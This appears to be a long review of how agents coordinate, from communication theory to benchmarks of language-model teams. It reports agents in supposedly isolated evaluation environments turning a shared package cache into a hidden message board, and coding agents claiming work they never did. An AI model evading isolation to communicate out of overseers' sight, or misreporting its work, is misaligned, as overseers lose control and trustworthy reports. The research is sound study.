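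Goldman and Zilberstein also showed that agents need only ever send their latest observation or nothing, provided that the combined observations reveal the full state, the agents exchange messages jointly, and all messages cost the same. Under these conditions, sending instructions or promises can't improve on that, although it may make a good policy easier to find. The result fails when some messages cost more than others, as they do when a company pays for a language model by the length of its text. A robot might then do better to send only one of its two coordinates.

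### Deciding when to send

Because the best messaging policy is hard to compute, practical systems use simpler rules. STEAM, a teamwork program that Tambe described in 1997, multiplies the probability that the agents will fail to coordinate by the cost of that failure, and sends a message if the result exceeds the cost of the message. For a warehouse agent that finds bad stock, the product is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, so in this case the rule gives the same threshold as the table.

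Pynadath and Tambe tested such rules on two simulated helicopters crossing enemy territory. An escort destroys a radar unit somewhere along the route, and a transport flies low and slowly until it knows that the radar is gone. The escort can report the destruction but incurs a penalty for doing so, and the transport may see it happen anyway. The researchers varied the penalty and the transport's chance of seeing the destruction, and compared each rule with one that calculated, when the radar was destroyed, whether it was better to report or stay silent.

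Always reporting lost 0.161 on average against that benchmark and never reporting lost 0.160, but the two rules did badly in opposite conditions. Always reporting did worst when message costs were high and the transport would probably have seen the explosion anyway. STEAM lost only 0.063 or 0.083, depending on the cost assigned to a failure. It still tended to send too many messages when message costs were high and the transport was unlikely to see the explosion, because it ignored details such as how far the transport still had to fly.

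A search through all possible policies found one that did slightly better than the benchmark when the transport was likely to see the explosion. Under this policy, the escort waits one step, checks how far the transport has moved, and sends the message only if its speed shows that it is still flying low. Pynadath and Tambe had not programmed this inference into the escort. The improvement averaged 0.011 across all the conditions and was 0.12 at most.

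### The least that agents must exchange

The number of messages matters as well as the resources each one uses, and some tasks need far more communication than others. Andrew Yao began the study of communication complexity in 1979. In its basic form, two parties each hold part of an input and want to compute something that depends on both parts. The communication complexity of the task is the fewest bits they must exchange in the worst case, however much each computes alone. One party can always send its entire part, so researchers look for methods that need fewer bits.

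Suppose two agents each hold an n-bit copy of a customer record. To find out whether the two copies together contain an even number of ones, one agent can send a single bit indicating whether its own count is even. To be certain that the copies are identical, no method does much better in the worst case than sending the whole record. But if the agents accept a small chance of error, one can send a randomly chosen fingerprint of the record, whose length needs to grow only with the logarithm of n.

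Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, apply a similar analysis to a mathematical model of transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. They divide an input equally among several agents and count the messages needed for three kinds of task:

- **Recall** needs a fixed number of messages, however many agents there are. If ten agents each hold some of the shop's customer files, only the one with the right file has to send the address.
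- **State tracking** needs a number of messages proportional to the number of agents. To find the final result of a long series of changes, each agent works out the combined effect of its own portion and passes that on.
- **Multi-hop reasoning** needs a number of messages proportional to the number of steps. Finding the depot of the courier that serves a customer's district may take one exchange to identify the courier and another to find its depot.

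Splitting the input among agents can make state tracking much faster because the agents work in parallel. It doesn't speed up recall or, in the worst case, multi-hop reasoning, but it lets the agents handle an input too long for one context window. It doesn't reduce the total computation by more than a constant factor in any of these cases. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also ran the best methods on pretrained language models, and the accuracy and amount of communication closely matched their predictions.

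These minimums assume that messages arrive. When some may not, agents face a problem that more messages cannot completely solve.

### When a warning may be lost

Suppose the shop's agents report only bad signals, but a tenth of their warnings never arrive. Exactly one signal is bad in 32% of orders. If the warning is lost, the other agent acts alone and the team loses 4. The average reward falls by 0.32 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.128, to about 6.27 − 0.4c.

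Because messages can be lost, silence no longer proves that the stock is good. A payment agent that hears nothing can still be about 97.6% sure that it is, which is enough to justify charging the card. The same loss rate would do much more damage if the agents reported only good news and acted only after hearing it. They would then earn about 4.72 even with free messages, which is less than they earn with no messages, because good news is common and each lost report leaves one agent acting alone.

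The warehouse agent could ask for an acknowledgement of each warning. But the acknowledgement may get lost too, so the payment agent wouldn't know whether it had arrived. The coordinated attack problem, which the computer scientist Jim Gray introduced in 1978, shows why the agents can't reach certainty this way.

Two generals are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone will lose. They have no plan yet, and can communicate only through a messenger whom the enemy may capture. General A sends "Let's attack at dawn", and the messenger arrives safely. A doesn't know the message arrived, so B sends an acknowledgement. Now B doesn't know whether the acknowledgement arrived, and A would have to acknowledge it in turn.

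Halpern and Moses (1990) show in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* that no finite number of messages is enough. Suppose some protocol did work, and take the case in which the generals attack after the fewest delivered messages. At least one message must have been delivered, or B would never have heard of the plan. Whoever sent the last one attacks without knowing whether it arrived, and so would also attack if it had been lost. Since the protocol never lets one general attack alone, the other would then attack too. The generals would therefore attack after one fewer delivered message, which contradicts the assumption that this was the fewest.

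Each delivered message adds at most one level of knowledge. After the first, B knows the plan. After the second, A knows that B knows it, and after the third, B knows that A knows that B knows it. Common knowledge requires every level. Halpern and Moses prove that under any correct protocol the generals have common knowledge of the attack when they attack. They also prove that if messages can fail in this way, sending them cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have become so anyway. The generals therefore never attack, even if every message is delivered.

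The same holds if every message eventually arrives but may take any length of time. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* restates the result that, in such a system, it can never be common knowledge that a message has arrived. Even a short, known limit on the delay may not help. If a message without a timestamp takes either no time or one second, each further level of "A knows that B knows" takes another second to establish, so the agents never reach common knowledge, which requires infinitely many levels.

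### What the theorem rules out

If agents' decision to act depends on messages that may not arrive, the result rules out a guarantee that they will act together. Halpern and Moses also rule out a weaker guarantee for the generals, that if one attacks, the other will eventually attack.

Unreliable messages can't create common knowledge, but they can bring agents to any particular finite level of knowledge, and many tasks need only one or two levels. Agents can also have common knowledge without exchanging messages. If they share a clock, it becomes common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock. Generals who had agreed beforehand to attack at dawn would not need a messenger.

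The theorem doesn't rule out coordination with high probability, which is what matters most for a business process. If the lamp shop insisted that neither agent ever act alone, then with unreliable messages and fixed rules it could only tell both always to act, which earns 2.8, or both always to hold, which earns 0. If it accepts an occasional mistake, it can earn about 6.27 before message costs, more than twice as much.

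### Practical substitutes for common knowledge

An acknowledgement is enough when only one side needs to know something. Suppose the payment agent must not charge the card until the stock agent has reserved a lamp. The payment agent needs confirmation of the reservation, but the stock agent doesn't need to know that the confirmation arrived. If the payment agent hears nothing, it can ask again. This may delay the order, but the payment agent won't charge the card too early.

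Deadlines help when the network can guarantee delivery within a fixed time. If agents share a clock and a message includes its send time, the fact that it was sent becomes common knowledge once the maximum delay has passed. If their clocks differ slightly, they can still coordinate to within a small interval. Deadlines also make silence informative, because an agent can treat a missing warning as good news only once it knows that any warning would have arrived by then.

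Databases often need something stronger, because several machines must either all complete a transaction or all cancel it. Gray and Lamport (2004), in *Consensus on Transaction Commit*, describe the standard method, two-phase commit. With the shop's three agents and a separate coordinator, it would work like this:

1. The stock agent reserves a lamp and tells the coordinator that it is prepared.
2. The coordinator asks the payment and delivery agents to prepare.
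3. The payment agent places a hold on the customer's money, the delivery agent reserves a courier, and both report that they are prepared.
4. The coordinator tells all three agents to commit.

This takes eight messages, or 3N − 1 for N agents. If an agent doesn't respond in time during the third step, the coordinator cancels the order. No agent can commit while another cancels, so the shop never takes money for a lamp it has released to someone else.

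However, if the coordinator fails after all the agents have prepared, they can't tell whether it decided to commit or cancel. They have to keep the lamp, the money and the courier reserved until someone repairs the coordinator. Gray and Lamport propose Paxos Commit, which uses several coordinators and can continue as long as a majority of them work. With three coordinators, it can tolerate one failure, but it requires more messages.

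Both methods are consistent with the coordinated attack result. They guarantee that the agents never make opposite final decisions, but they guarantee a decision only if enough of the network works for long enough. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that some such condition is unavoidable. If even one process may fail and there are no limits on timing, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee that the processes will agree and eventually decide.

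Gray and Lamport also assume that a failed process stops without taking wrong actions or losing its state. A language model might report that it has reserved a lamp when it hasn't. The coordinator would then commit an order that the shop can't fill, so a commit protocol for such agents needs a way to check their reports.

Agents can also act before they are certain, and undo the action if something goes wrong. *SagaLLM* (2025) applies this to language-model agents using sagas, a database method from Garcia-Molina and Salem. Each operation in a saga either finishes completely or has no effect, and a later failure triggers compensating actions for the operations that have finished. For example, the payment agent would refund the card if the last lamp turned out to be broken. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises *SagaLLM* for relying on prompts to find the right compensating action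 and its inputs, since the model may invent them.

Messages are also less valuable when actions are easy to reverse. If refunds and unpacking reduced the loss from acting alone from 4 to 1, the shop's agents would earn 6.08 without communicating. Messages could then add at most 0.32, and reporting bad news would be worthwhile only when c was below 0.8. But some actions, such as sending a customer's details to the wrong person, can't really be undone.

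The agents can also repeat important messages. If each copy of a warning has an independent 10% chance of being lost, sending two reduces the chance of losing both to 1%. The average reward rises from 6.272 − 0.4c to about 6.387 − 0.8c, so the second copy is worth sending when c is below about 0.29. Each further copy adds less, and repetition doesn't help at all if one broken connection loses every copy.

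### Coordinating without a channel

Agents that have to coordinate without exchanging messages can follow a convention they learned beforehand. Halpern and Moses give the example of a red traffic light, whose meaning is common knowledge among licensed drivers. For software, they describe the equivalent as information a designer puts into the processors before they join the system. The lamp shop's shared instruction to act on good signals is a convention of this kind.

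Without a convention, agents may still choose the same option because it stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling called such options focal points. For example, two people who have to meet in a park but haven't agreed where might both go to the main entrance. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) compares more than 20 language models with people on such problems. It warns that models and people may fail to coordinate when they can't communicate much if different options stand out to each.

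Agents that think alike can still fail to coordinate. If two people lose each other in a park and both decide to wait, they will never meet. Two copies of a language model that see the same unassigned order may both take it, or both leave it for the other. They need something that distinguishes them, such as a rule that the agent with the lower number goes first.

Agents can also coordinate through traces they leave in a shared environment. Biologists call this stigmergy, a term first used to describe how termites build nests. *Ledger-State Stigmergy* (2026) cites Francis Heylighen's account, which has four parts: an agent, a medium, a trace the agent's action leaves in it, and a rule linking the trace to later actions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists shared documents, code repositories and task queues as examples among language-model agents. If the stock agent marks a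 lamp as reserved in the warehouse record, another agent that reads the record can avoid selling it, without either agent messaging the other.

In principle, a shared record can do more than messages can. Halpern and Moses note that if processors base all their knowledge on one common memory, whatever any of them knows is common knowledge. Language-model agents don't usually meet that condition, because each reads the record at a different time and works from the copy in its own context. Communicating through a record also takes compute, since each agent has to read it.

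Designers may not realise that their agents have a medium for communication. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (November 2026) tested nine models from three providers in groups of four agents. Two agents each held half of a computation, while the other two had tasks they could finish alone. All four could write to a shared store, but their instructions neither asked them to collaborate nor told them that others could read it. The experiments found that agents could coordinate through the store anyway. They also included a comparison in which each agent had a private store.

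The paper also describes a July 2026 incident at OpenAI, in evaluation environments that were supposed to isolate agents from one another. The agents noticed traces of each other's requests in a shared cache of software packages, then turned part of the cache into a message board and used it to organise.

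## Can language-model agents combine information that is split among them?

The theory in the last two sections assumes that an agent can use everything in its local view. To test whether language models can, researchers divide the facts behind an answer among several agents, let them talk, and compare their answer with that of one agent that has all the facts. A team may do worse because an agent never passed on a fact, or because the agents had every fact but combined them wrongly. Two of the main studies reach different conclusions about which is the real problem.

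### Calculations on divided data

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SILO-BENCH*, gave teams of agents 30 calculations to do, with the data divided equally among the members. The tasks come in three levels, based on communication complexity, the least that the agents must exchange:

- In the ten easiest tasks, each agent works out a result for its own share and someone combines the results. Finding the largest number in a long list is one example.
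- In the next ten, agents mostly need results from those who hold the neighbouring shares, as when they compute a running total.
- In the ten hardest, any share can affect any part of the answer, as when they sort the whole list.

Each team had 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 agents, all using the same model. The agents communicated by direct message, by broadcast or through shared files. Liu and colleagues told them that no agent could solve the task alone, but didn't assign roles. The models were DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, all released in 2025 with openly available weights. The researchers ran each combination of task, team size, channel and model once, for a total of 1,620 runs.

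DeepSeek had an average success rate of 36.9%, GPT-OSS 16.9% and Qwen 8.2%. DeepSeek's rate fell from 62.0% on the easiest level to 35.1% on the middle one and 11.7% on the hardest. It also fell as teams grew, from 61.2% for pairs to 18.1% for teams of 100. Over the same range of team sizes, GPT-OSS's rate fell from 34.4% to 6.4% and Qwen's from 17.2% to 1.3%. DeepSeek did best with broadcasts, and the other two did best with direct messages.

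The paper counts a run as a success only if every agent submits the complete, correct answer. However, its percentages seem to be the average share of agents that did so. Each model tried each task six times per channel, once for each team size, so the share of successful runs could only be a multiple of one sixth, but the paper reports rates such as 99% and 52%. Under either measure, an agent that finds the answer adds little to its team's score unless it also convinces the others. Most business processes don't require every agent to have the answer. If 100 agents each count the lamps in a different warehouse, the shop needs only one of them to know the total.

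Liu and colleagues also gave a single GPT-OSS agent all the data that a team would have shared, to separate the effects of coordination and task difficulty. The table shows success rates for some team sizes.

| Amount of data | Easiest level, one agent | Easiest level, team | Hardest level, one agent | Hardest level, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For 2 agents | 96.7% | 82.0% | 80.0% | 41.0% |
| For 10 agents | 76.7% | 51.3% | 60.0% | 9.0% |
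| For 50 agents | 33.3% | 18.0% | 26.7% | 0% |
| For 100 agents | 20.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0% |

Each agent's share stayed the same size, so a team of 100 had fifty times as much data as a pair. On the easiest level, the single agent's success rate fell about as steeply as the team's, so much of the decline with team size comes from longer problems rather than from coordination. But on the hardest level, even a pair had a coordination gap of 39 percentage points.

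The size of the gap is uncertain because the team scores compared here don't match the paper's main results for the same model. GPT-OSS pairs average 61.7% over the three levels in this comparison but 34.4% in the main results. If the lower figure is right, the gap is larger than the table shows.

Even the largest teams' data would usually have fit into one context window, so a designer who could use a single agent for these tasks should have done so.

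### Did the agents have the information?

Liu and colleagues conclude that agents gather information well but fail to integrate it. They base this partly on a score for partial correctness. On the easiest level, DeepSeek's partial score was 88.0% and its success rate 62.0%. They infer from these scores that the agents held nearly all the information they needed. But on this level, the partial score gives credit for any answer within a certain distance of the truth. An agent that averages 90 of 100 shares may well get that close without seeing the other ten.

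The logs are better evidence. The paper classifies about 300 runs, half of which succeeded. The most common problem, found in 37.2% of the runs, was that an agent submitted its answer before hearing from enough of the others. One agent, for example, submitted a checksum for 100 shares after hearing from only 28 agents. In 29.9% of the runs, agents submitted different answers, and in 28.6% an agent had received all the data and still got the answer wrong. Some runs had more than one of these problems.

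Results on individual tasks give the paper's interpretation some support. To count the numbers in a certain range, each agent counts its own and one agent adds up the counts. To compute the checksum, each agent combines its numbers using XOR, which compares them bit by bit, and one agent combines the results the same way. Both tasks need only one number from each agent, and one missing number can spoil either answer. Yet DeepSeek averaged 71.0% on the count and 6.1% on the checksum, so the calculation probably explains most of the difference.

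That kind of failure may have little to do with teamwork, though. For some of the tasks, a calculator might have helped more than better coordination. An agent can get its own part of the checksum wrong before it sends any messages, and these agents had no tool for running code.

DeepSeek's agents used only 7.5% of their context windows on average, so lack of space doesn't explain the failures. By Liu and colleagues' figures, a DeepSeek agent sent about 3 messages in a team of two and about 14 in a team of 100. They report that communication became sparser as teams grew because they measure messages per possible pair of agents, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of agents.

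DeepSeek's agents did somewhat better when they had a round to discuss strategy before exchanging data by direct message. Their success rate rose from 39.9% to 47.2% on the middle level and from 11.5% to 17.8% on the hardest. On the hardest level, teams in which one agent became the hub for messages never succeeded, while teams without a hub succeeded 33.3% of the time. The authors suggest that the hub was overwhelmed. But hubs weren't assigned at random, so teams may also have turned to one because they were already struggling.

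### Facts that nobody asks for

The agents in those experiments knew that they were missing information, but people in a meeting often don't realise when they are. Social psychologists study this situation using hidden profiles, a type of group task that dates back to Stasser and Titus in 1985. Everyone in the group gets the same set of facts, which favours a wrong option, and each member also gets at least one fact that nobody else has. The right option becomes clear only when the group combines all the facts, and members don't know which of their facts are private.

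*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) adapted the method for language models. Its benchmark, HiddenBench, has 65 tasks. In one of them, four village leaders must choose whether to evacuate people over a bridge, through a tunnel or up a hill. They all know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails up the hill, so the hill looks like a bad choice. One leader also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a huge fire has blocked the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, leaving the driveway up the hill.

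The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, mostly in groups of four copies of the same model. After discussion, the agents chose the right option 30.1% of the time on average, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts from the start. Both conditions used the same models, facts and options, so poor individual reasoning can't explain the gap. Gemini-2.5-Pro had the best group result, 67.1%, but it scored 98.1% alone.

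GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the tasks, and Li and colleagues kept only those that it usually solved with all the facts and rarely solved with one agent's share. This selection guarantees a large initial difference between GPT-4.1's scores in these two conditions, but most of the stronger models also scored above 80% with all the facts.

People find such tasks hard too. On three of them, discussion raised people's accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5%, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. It raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 agents from 0.8% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% for agents that had all the facts. Discussion recovered about half of the accuracy people lost because the facts were split, but less than a third of what the agents lost.

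Li and colleagues then changed how the agents communicated on 18 of the tasks:

| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Discussion, with an extra agent summarising each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Two rounds of exchanging facts and doubts, then a vote | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Each agent's first message includes all its facts | 92.6% | 98.2% |

When every agent disclosed everything, the groups did about as well as a single agent with all the facts, so they could combine the information but had failed to share it. Liu and colleagues concluded the opposite, but both conclusions can be right for their own tasks. A language model can easily combine a dozen sentences about roads and rivers, but combining a hundred checksums without a calculator is difficult. In both studies, agents often settled on an answer too early.

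In the exchange of facts and doubts, each agent names one or two relevant facts and gives a reason why the leading option may be wrong. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs. The same models did much better with this procedure, so their losses in ordinary discussion are coordination failures in the strict sense. The size of the improvement is less certain. Fifteen of the 18 tasks were a random sample, yet Gemini-2.5-Flash scored only 17.3% on them in ordinary discussion, compared with 55.0% on the whole benchmark. The procedure helped that model much less if its score is compared with 55.0%.

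Simply telling agents to share all information was less effective, raising GPT-4.1's score on three tasks from 23.3% to 46.7%. The standard prompt may be part of the reason, because it limits each message to one or two sentences. In the evacuation task, each agent has eight facts and can't tell which one is private, so it may use its sentences on facts that everyone knows.

Adding an agent told to disagree raised GPT-4.1's score from 23.3% to 49.2% but reduced Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%, again on a few tasks. Discussion also helped less in larger groups, improving accuracy by 34.8 points with three agents and by 0.6 with seven. However, the larger groups had different tasks, with only five for each group size, and groups of six gained more than groups of five. *Consilience* (2026), an August paper on managing such discussions, still describes existing methods as only partial solutions.

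### Two halves of a map

An agent has an easier problem when it can see what information it is missing, because it knows what to ask. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on six-by-six mazes. Two agents each got a map with about half the squares replaced by question marks, and the two maps together showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on every move but could describe the maze however they liked. Another model then read the conversation and extracted their route.

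The study also tested agents working alone, with either the complete map or both half-maps. The half-map condition controls for the work of piecing the maze together, so any further drop in performance comes from having to do that work with another agent. About a third of the models did significantly worse with two half-maps than with a complete one. Nearly all did worse when they had to work with a copy of themselves.

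The comparison somewhat favours the single agent because it could review its whole route before submitting it, while a pair made its moves one at a time and lost if it stepped into a wall.

Results for pairs varied widely by model. Two copies of GPT-5 solved 97% of the mazes, and Davidson and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to the automatic grading. The rate was 84% for Grok-4, 72% for Claude Opus 4.1, 66% for o3, 23% for GPT-4.1 and 1% for GPT-4.1-mini, although GPT-4.1-mini could solve such mazes alone. GPT-5 also lost very little on mazes of up to ten by ten squares, so the gap had almost disappeared on this task for the strongest model of 2025.

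Some pairs failed because they never agreed on how to describe the maze. In one conversation, a Grok-3 agent gave each square's row before its column, while its partner used the reverse order. The start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in either order, so the mismatch wasn't obvious. In one quoted opening message, o3 defined its coordinates, listed its whole map and asked about particular hidden squares. GPT-4.1-mini described only its first possible moves and asked what its partner could see nearby.

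Across 53 pairings, those that did more to establish a shared understanding of the maze also got further through it, with a correlation of 0.69. Stronger models may be better at both, so this doesn't prove that the shared understanding caused the success.

An experiment with the opening message gives better evidence. It used relay inference, in which a strong model begins the conversation and a weaker one takes over. A single message from o3 substantially improved the results of GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. Since o3 had seen only half the map, it couldn't give them the route. Its message established a convention for the rest of the conversation, as a designer's instruction could for the lamp shop's agents.

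Bringing in o3 later helped less, perhaps because it tended to imitate the weaker model's way of talking. Speaking order also mattered in mixed pairs. Davidson and colleagues scored each pair by the fraction of the distance to the goal it covered, so reaching the goal scored 1. A pair of o3 and GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when it spoke second. Two copies of GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.39.

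### Coordination over thousands of steps

A maze takes fewer than ten moves to solve, but many processes last much longer. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) introduces Alem, a survival game that can run for 10,000 steps. Three agents explore, gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. Each sees its own surroundings and some information about its teammates, and can broadcast messages. Some jobs require several agents to act on the same target in the same step. In others, one agent must finish what another started before time runs out.

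On the hardest setting, 13 models earned an average of 6.2% of the maximum reward, from 0.9% for Llama-3.1-8B to 15.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, the maximum is a poor guide to what a good team could achieve. Three of the authors played together for up to two hours and earned 22.1%, though they used only 455 steps. Agents trained on the game for a billion steps earned 15.3%.

A model could be good at the game without being good at coordination. GPT-5.4 earned 11.8% of the available reward for ordinary achievements but only 4.2% of the reward for coordinated ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 13.8% of the ordinary reward and 17.5% of the coordination reward, slightly less than the human team's 18.9% for coordination.

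Tessera and colleagues report that performance was also lower than in a single-agent version of the game. That comparison helps separate the difficulty of coordination from the difficulty of the game. It doesn't isolate the effect of splitting information, because agents in Alem can know exactly what to do and still fail if one arrives a step late. Jobs that allowed a short delay between two agents' actions were generally easier than jobs that required them to act at the same time.

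In a test where the agents could not send messages, the coordination reward fell from 17.5% to 5.3% for Gemini and from 8.8% to 3.8% for Gemma 4 31B, a smaller open model. Their ordinary rewards changed much less. The agents were therefore exchanging useful information, even though they used it imperfectly. Gemini's messages dealt with timing more often than Gemma's (35.7% versus 21.7%), which may help explain why Gemini coordinated better.

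Gemini also made better use of the private notes that each agent could carry from one step to the next. It often wrote down a sequence of future actions, while Gemma mostly recorded its current situation. Without notes, Gemini's coordination reward fell to 13.1%, but Gemma's hardly changed. This matters in any long process, because an agent that has agreed to do something ten steps later has to remember it.

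Mixing different models in a team didn't improve coordination. All six mixed teams earned less coordination reward than their members averaged in single-model teams, by 3.3 percentage points on average. Five of the six earned more reward for ordinary achievements. This is early evidence from only six teams, but it suggests that adding a stronger model may help a team achieve more without improving its coordination.

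The newest models in these four studies date from April 2026. GPT-5's results show that the gap can nearly close when the task is short and each agent can see what it lacks. The studies don't show whether models released in the second half of 2026 have narrowed the gap for hidden profiles, large teams or long tasks.

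## Why do agents working side by side produce parts that do not fit?

The teams in the last section had to reach one answer together. In much office and engineering work, each agent instead makes its own part, and someone puts the parts together at the end. Software is convenient to study because tests can show whether the assembled program works.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this kind of work, with 652 tasks from 12 open-source code libraries. In each task, two coding agents start from the same code and must each add a different feature. Each has its own copy of the code in an isolated workspace and sees only the description of its own feature. The agents can message each other freely, and each message appears in the recipient's next prompt. Each agent can take up to 100 actions.

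When the agents finish, Git, the standard program for tracking versions of code, tries to merge their changes. Git can usually combine changes to different parts of a file, but it reports a merge conflict if both agents changed the same part. The benchmark then tries keeping both agents' text and, if that fails, uses a small language model trained to fix trivial conflicts. The pair succeeds only if the merged program passes the tests for both features.

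The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines, but the researchers chose ones that overlap. In 77% of tasks, their reference solutions for the two features conflict. They also wrote combined solutions that passed all the tests, so the features are compatible.

The table compares pairs with a single agent that had to add both features.

| Model | One agent | Pair with messages | Pair without messages |
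|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 27% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 15% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% | 15% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 6% | 5% | 3% |

Khatua and colleagues summarise the two best models' rate as about 25%, roughly half that of a single agent. The figures in the table are slightly higher because they come from the paper's detailed counts.

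Some pairs must have failed because an agent couldn't write its own feature. In a later version of the paper, presented at a conference in October 2026, Khatua and colleagues looked at tasks where each agent could add its own feature when working alone, and found that pairs of the best models still failed about half the time. They also report that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, compared with three out of ten for agents, so dividing these tasks between two workers doesn't make them impossible.

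The gap between pairs and single agents was largest on tasks of medium difficulty. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents have effort to spare for coordination on easy tasks but not on harder ones. However, they measured difficulty by how many of the five models failed the task alone. On the hardest tasks no single agent succeeded, so pairs couldn't do worse and the gap had to disappear.

They also tested larger teams on a subset of 46 tasks, which was evidently much easier than the full benchmark. Success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent brought its own feature, larger teams also had more features to get right. If every feature had the same independent chance of passing, a rate of 68.6% for two features would imply about 57% for three and 47% for four. The measured rates are lower, so the extra features probably don't explain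 the whole decline, but this is a rough comparison on few tasks. *CoCoBench* (2026), which has agents plan physical tasks together, found a much smaller decline over the same team sizes, from 48.8% to 45.8% and 43.1%.

### Agreeing where to edit and what to build

The agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages, divided about equally among plans, questions and updates. Messages significantly reduced merge conflicts for four of the five models, but didn't significantly raise success for any of them.

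The merging procedure explains part of this, because messages mainly helped with conflicts that software could repair afterwards. With Git's ordinary merge alone, messages raised GPT-5's success rate from 13.9% to 20.4%. Once the two extra merging steps had repaired many of the conflicts between agents that hadn't communicated, the success rate was 27.9% with or without messages.

Khatua and colleagues distinguish between agreeing where to edit, which prevents merge conflicts, and agreeing what to build, which the finished program also needs. Their main example is a function in Jinja, a library for filling in text templates, that groups items, such as customers by city. One agent had to add an option, off by default, to treat "CA" and "ca" as different cities. The other had to add an option to list the groups in reverse order. Both options belong in the same few lines of code, where the function's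 inputs are listed.

The agents exchanged ten messages, totalling more than 3,000 words, mostly about file names and line numbers. They agreed on who would edit lines 1161 to 1230 and where the second option would go. To avoid a conflict, the second agent then added both options to its own copy and reported that the first option was on by default. Nobody corrected this claim, and the pair failed.

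Khatua and colleagues argue that one message giving the exact default would have prevented this. But they also report that the first agent had mentioned that the option should match a similar function, where the equivalent setting is off. The second agent had at least part of the fact it needed and didn't use it, so more information might not have been enough. Someone also had to notice that the two agents had given different values.

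The standard prompt may also have led agents to talk mostly about line numbers. It included instructions to prevent merge conflicts, to give exact file paths and line numbers, and to "coordinate line-by-line to ensure no overlap", but none to agree on names, default values or behaviour. The researchers had added these instructions because earlier agents sent vague messages and edited the same lines, and they report that improving the prompt helped only marginally.

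Two changes can be incompatible even when they merge without a conflict. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example that could happen at the lamp shop. One agent makes the website faster by keeping a saved copy of each price. It also changes the existing price-update function to clear that copy. Another agent adds a function that updates many prices at once by writing directly to the database. Each change works alone, and Git merges them without a conflict. But when the shop uses the new function to cut a price from 100 to 80, customers still see 100 because the new function doesn't clear the saved copy.

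Xia and colleagues tested this kind of failure using 12 functions from Django, a toolkit for building websites. A GPT-5.5 agent wrote code that called a function while a script changed how the function worked or had to be called. The combined program failed in 105 of 108 runs. When the agent received a short, complete description of the other change, 82% of runs succeeded. This is good evidence that a message describing the content of a change can help, but a template wrote the message after the change was finished. Agents working at the same time would have to describe plans that might still change.

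These failure rates don't show how common the problem is. Xia and colleagues also had agents redo 417 pairs of real Django changes that developers had reviewed and accepted. Combining the agents' work caused a new failure in only one of 834 runs. But development and review may have made those changes compatible, so the failure rate could be higher for unfinished work.

### Promises that a partner cannot check

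To find out why coordination broke down, Khatua and colleagues read the records of 50 failed runs and assigned each to one of three causes:

- **Wrong expectations about the partner (42%).** One agent clearly explains what it is doing, but the other acts as if that work didn't exist. In one run, each agent announced which part of a shared feature it would write and where, yet one of them went on as though the other's code would never arrive.
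- **Broken commitments (32%).** An agent doesn't do what it promised. In one run, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had done so. The check was missing from the merged program.
- **Failed communication (26%).** The agents don't exchange what they need to know. In one run, an agent asked, "Which approach would you prefer?" and never got an answer.

With only 50 runs, the true shares could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. The researchers also labeled every run with a coordination problem. Single agents fail more than half of these tasks too, so some runs may have had coding problems as well. Even so, the breakdown suggests that missing information was not the main difficulty, because in the largest group the agent had the relevant information and didn't act on it.

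Broken commitments are hard to detect because the agents work on separate copies of the code. Suppose agent A reports that it has added a function at line 50. If agent B opens line 50 in its own copy, it will see the old code whether or not the report is true. Asking A again produces only another report. B can verify the report only by getting A's code or testing the merged program, and in this experiment the merge happened after both agents had stopped.

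Khatua and colleagues recommend that agents paste the exact first line of a function into a message, agree exactly where each piece of code will go, and test the combined program before declaring it finished. A pasted line gives the partner something definite to write code for, but an agent can paste a line that it never saves, and only testing the combined program checks whether the promised code exists.

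They also suggest that agents ignore what their partners tell them for a deeper reason, which they call the trust paradox. Developers train models to be wary of claims they can't verify, because a user may be trying to mislead them. But agents in separate workspaces have to rely on such claims, so a model trained to verify first may fail to update its picture of what its partner has done.

This is a hypothesis, and the study didn't test it by varying how much the agents trusted each other. Some of its examples suggest the opposite. The partner of the agent that promised the missing check believed the promise and built on it, and more scepticism might have helped. Xia and colleagues' experiment is also evidence against a general inability to trust. Their GPT-5.5 agents usually wrote correct code for a function they couldn't see, using only a message. However, that message was accurate and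 complete, and it didn't come from another agent in the middle of its work.

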